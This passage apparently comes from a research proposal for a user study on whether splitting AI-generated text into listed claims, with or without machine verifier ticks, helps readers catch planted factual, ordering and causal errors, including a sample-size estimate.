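A direct test would use the same texts, evidence and planted errors in three displays: the whole text, a list of its claims, and both side by side. Each reader would see only one kind of display, so that experience with one could not affect how they used another. Half the readers in each group would also see machine verdicts, shown as ticks beside the list of claims or, in the whole-text display, as coloured underlining.

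The planted errors should include several kinds, because splitting could help with some and hide others.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Inside a listed claim | Ada Lovell's birth year is wrong. |
| Inside a claim missing from the list | The text gives the wrong birthplace, and the list doesn't mention a birthplace. |
| In the order of events | A text about a factory fire puts the inspector's earlier warning after the fire. |
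| In a causal link | A manager sold his shares for unrelated reasons, but the text blames the warning. |

Some texts in a user study should contain no errors, so that researchers can measure false alarms. Readers should mark the words they think are wrong and say why, since a reader can reject a faulty text for the wrong reason. Readers who see a list of claims should also be able to reject the order of events or the account as a whole, even when every claim is true.

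If splitting improves attention, readers of the list should find more wrong dates and names than readers of the whole text, without marking more correct details as wrong. If splitting hides the connections between claims, they should find fewer errors of order and cause. The list alone may give no sign of such errors, so it is more useful to compare the whole text with the side-by-side display. If readers who see both still miss more of these errors than readers of the text alone, the list is drawing their attention away from the text.

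To measure over-reliance on the verifier, researchers would deliberately plant errors in its verdicts. They could mark one in five false claims as correct and one in twenty true claims as incorrect, using the same errors in every display. They would then compare how often readers accept a false claim marked correct with how often other readers accept the same claim without a verdict. They could also leave certain false claims off the list and compare how often readers notice them in the text with how often readers given only the whole text do.

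All groups should also start with the same full documents as evidence. If readers of the list get a matching passage for every claim while the others get a folder of documents, any advantage of the list could come from the easier search. A second round could give everyone matched passages, attached to claims in the list or to phrases in the whole text. Researchers should record the time taken in both rounds, because finding slightly fewer errors in half the time might suit a casual reader but not a doctor.

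The experiment would need to be larger than most of these studies. Suppose readers of the whole text find 60% of the planted errors and readers of the list find 70%. Researchers would need about 350 results per group, each recording whether one reader found one error, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That assumes the results are independent, but results from the same reader tend to be alike, so 600 might be more realistic. With eight errors per reader, the six groups would need 75 readers each, or 450 in total. Comparing each kind of error separately would take more readers.

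Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes, so some texts should also contain real model errors. Experts should find these in advance by reading the whole text without seeing the list of claims.
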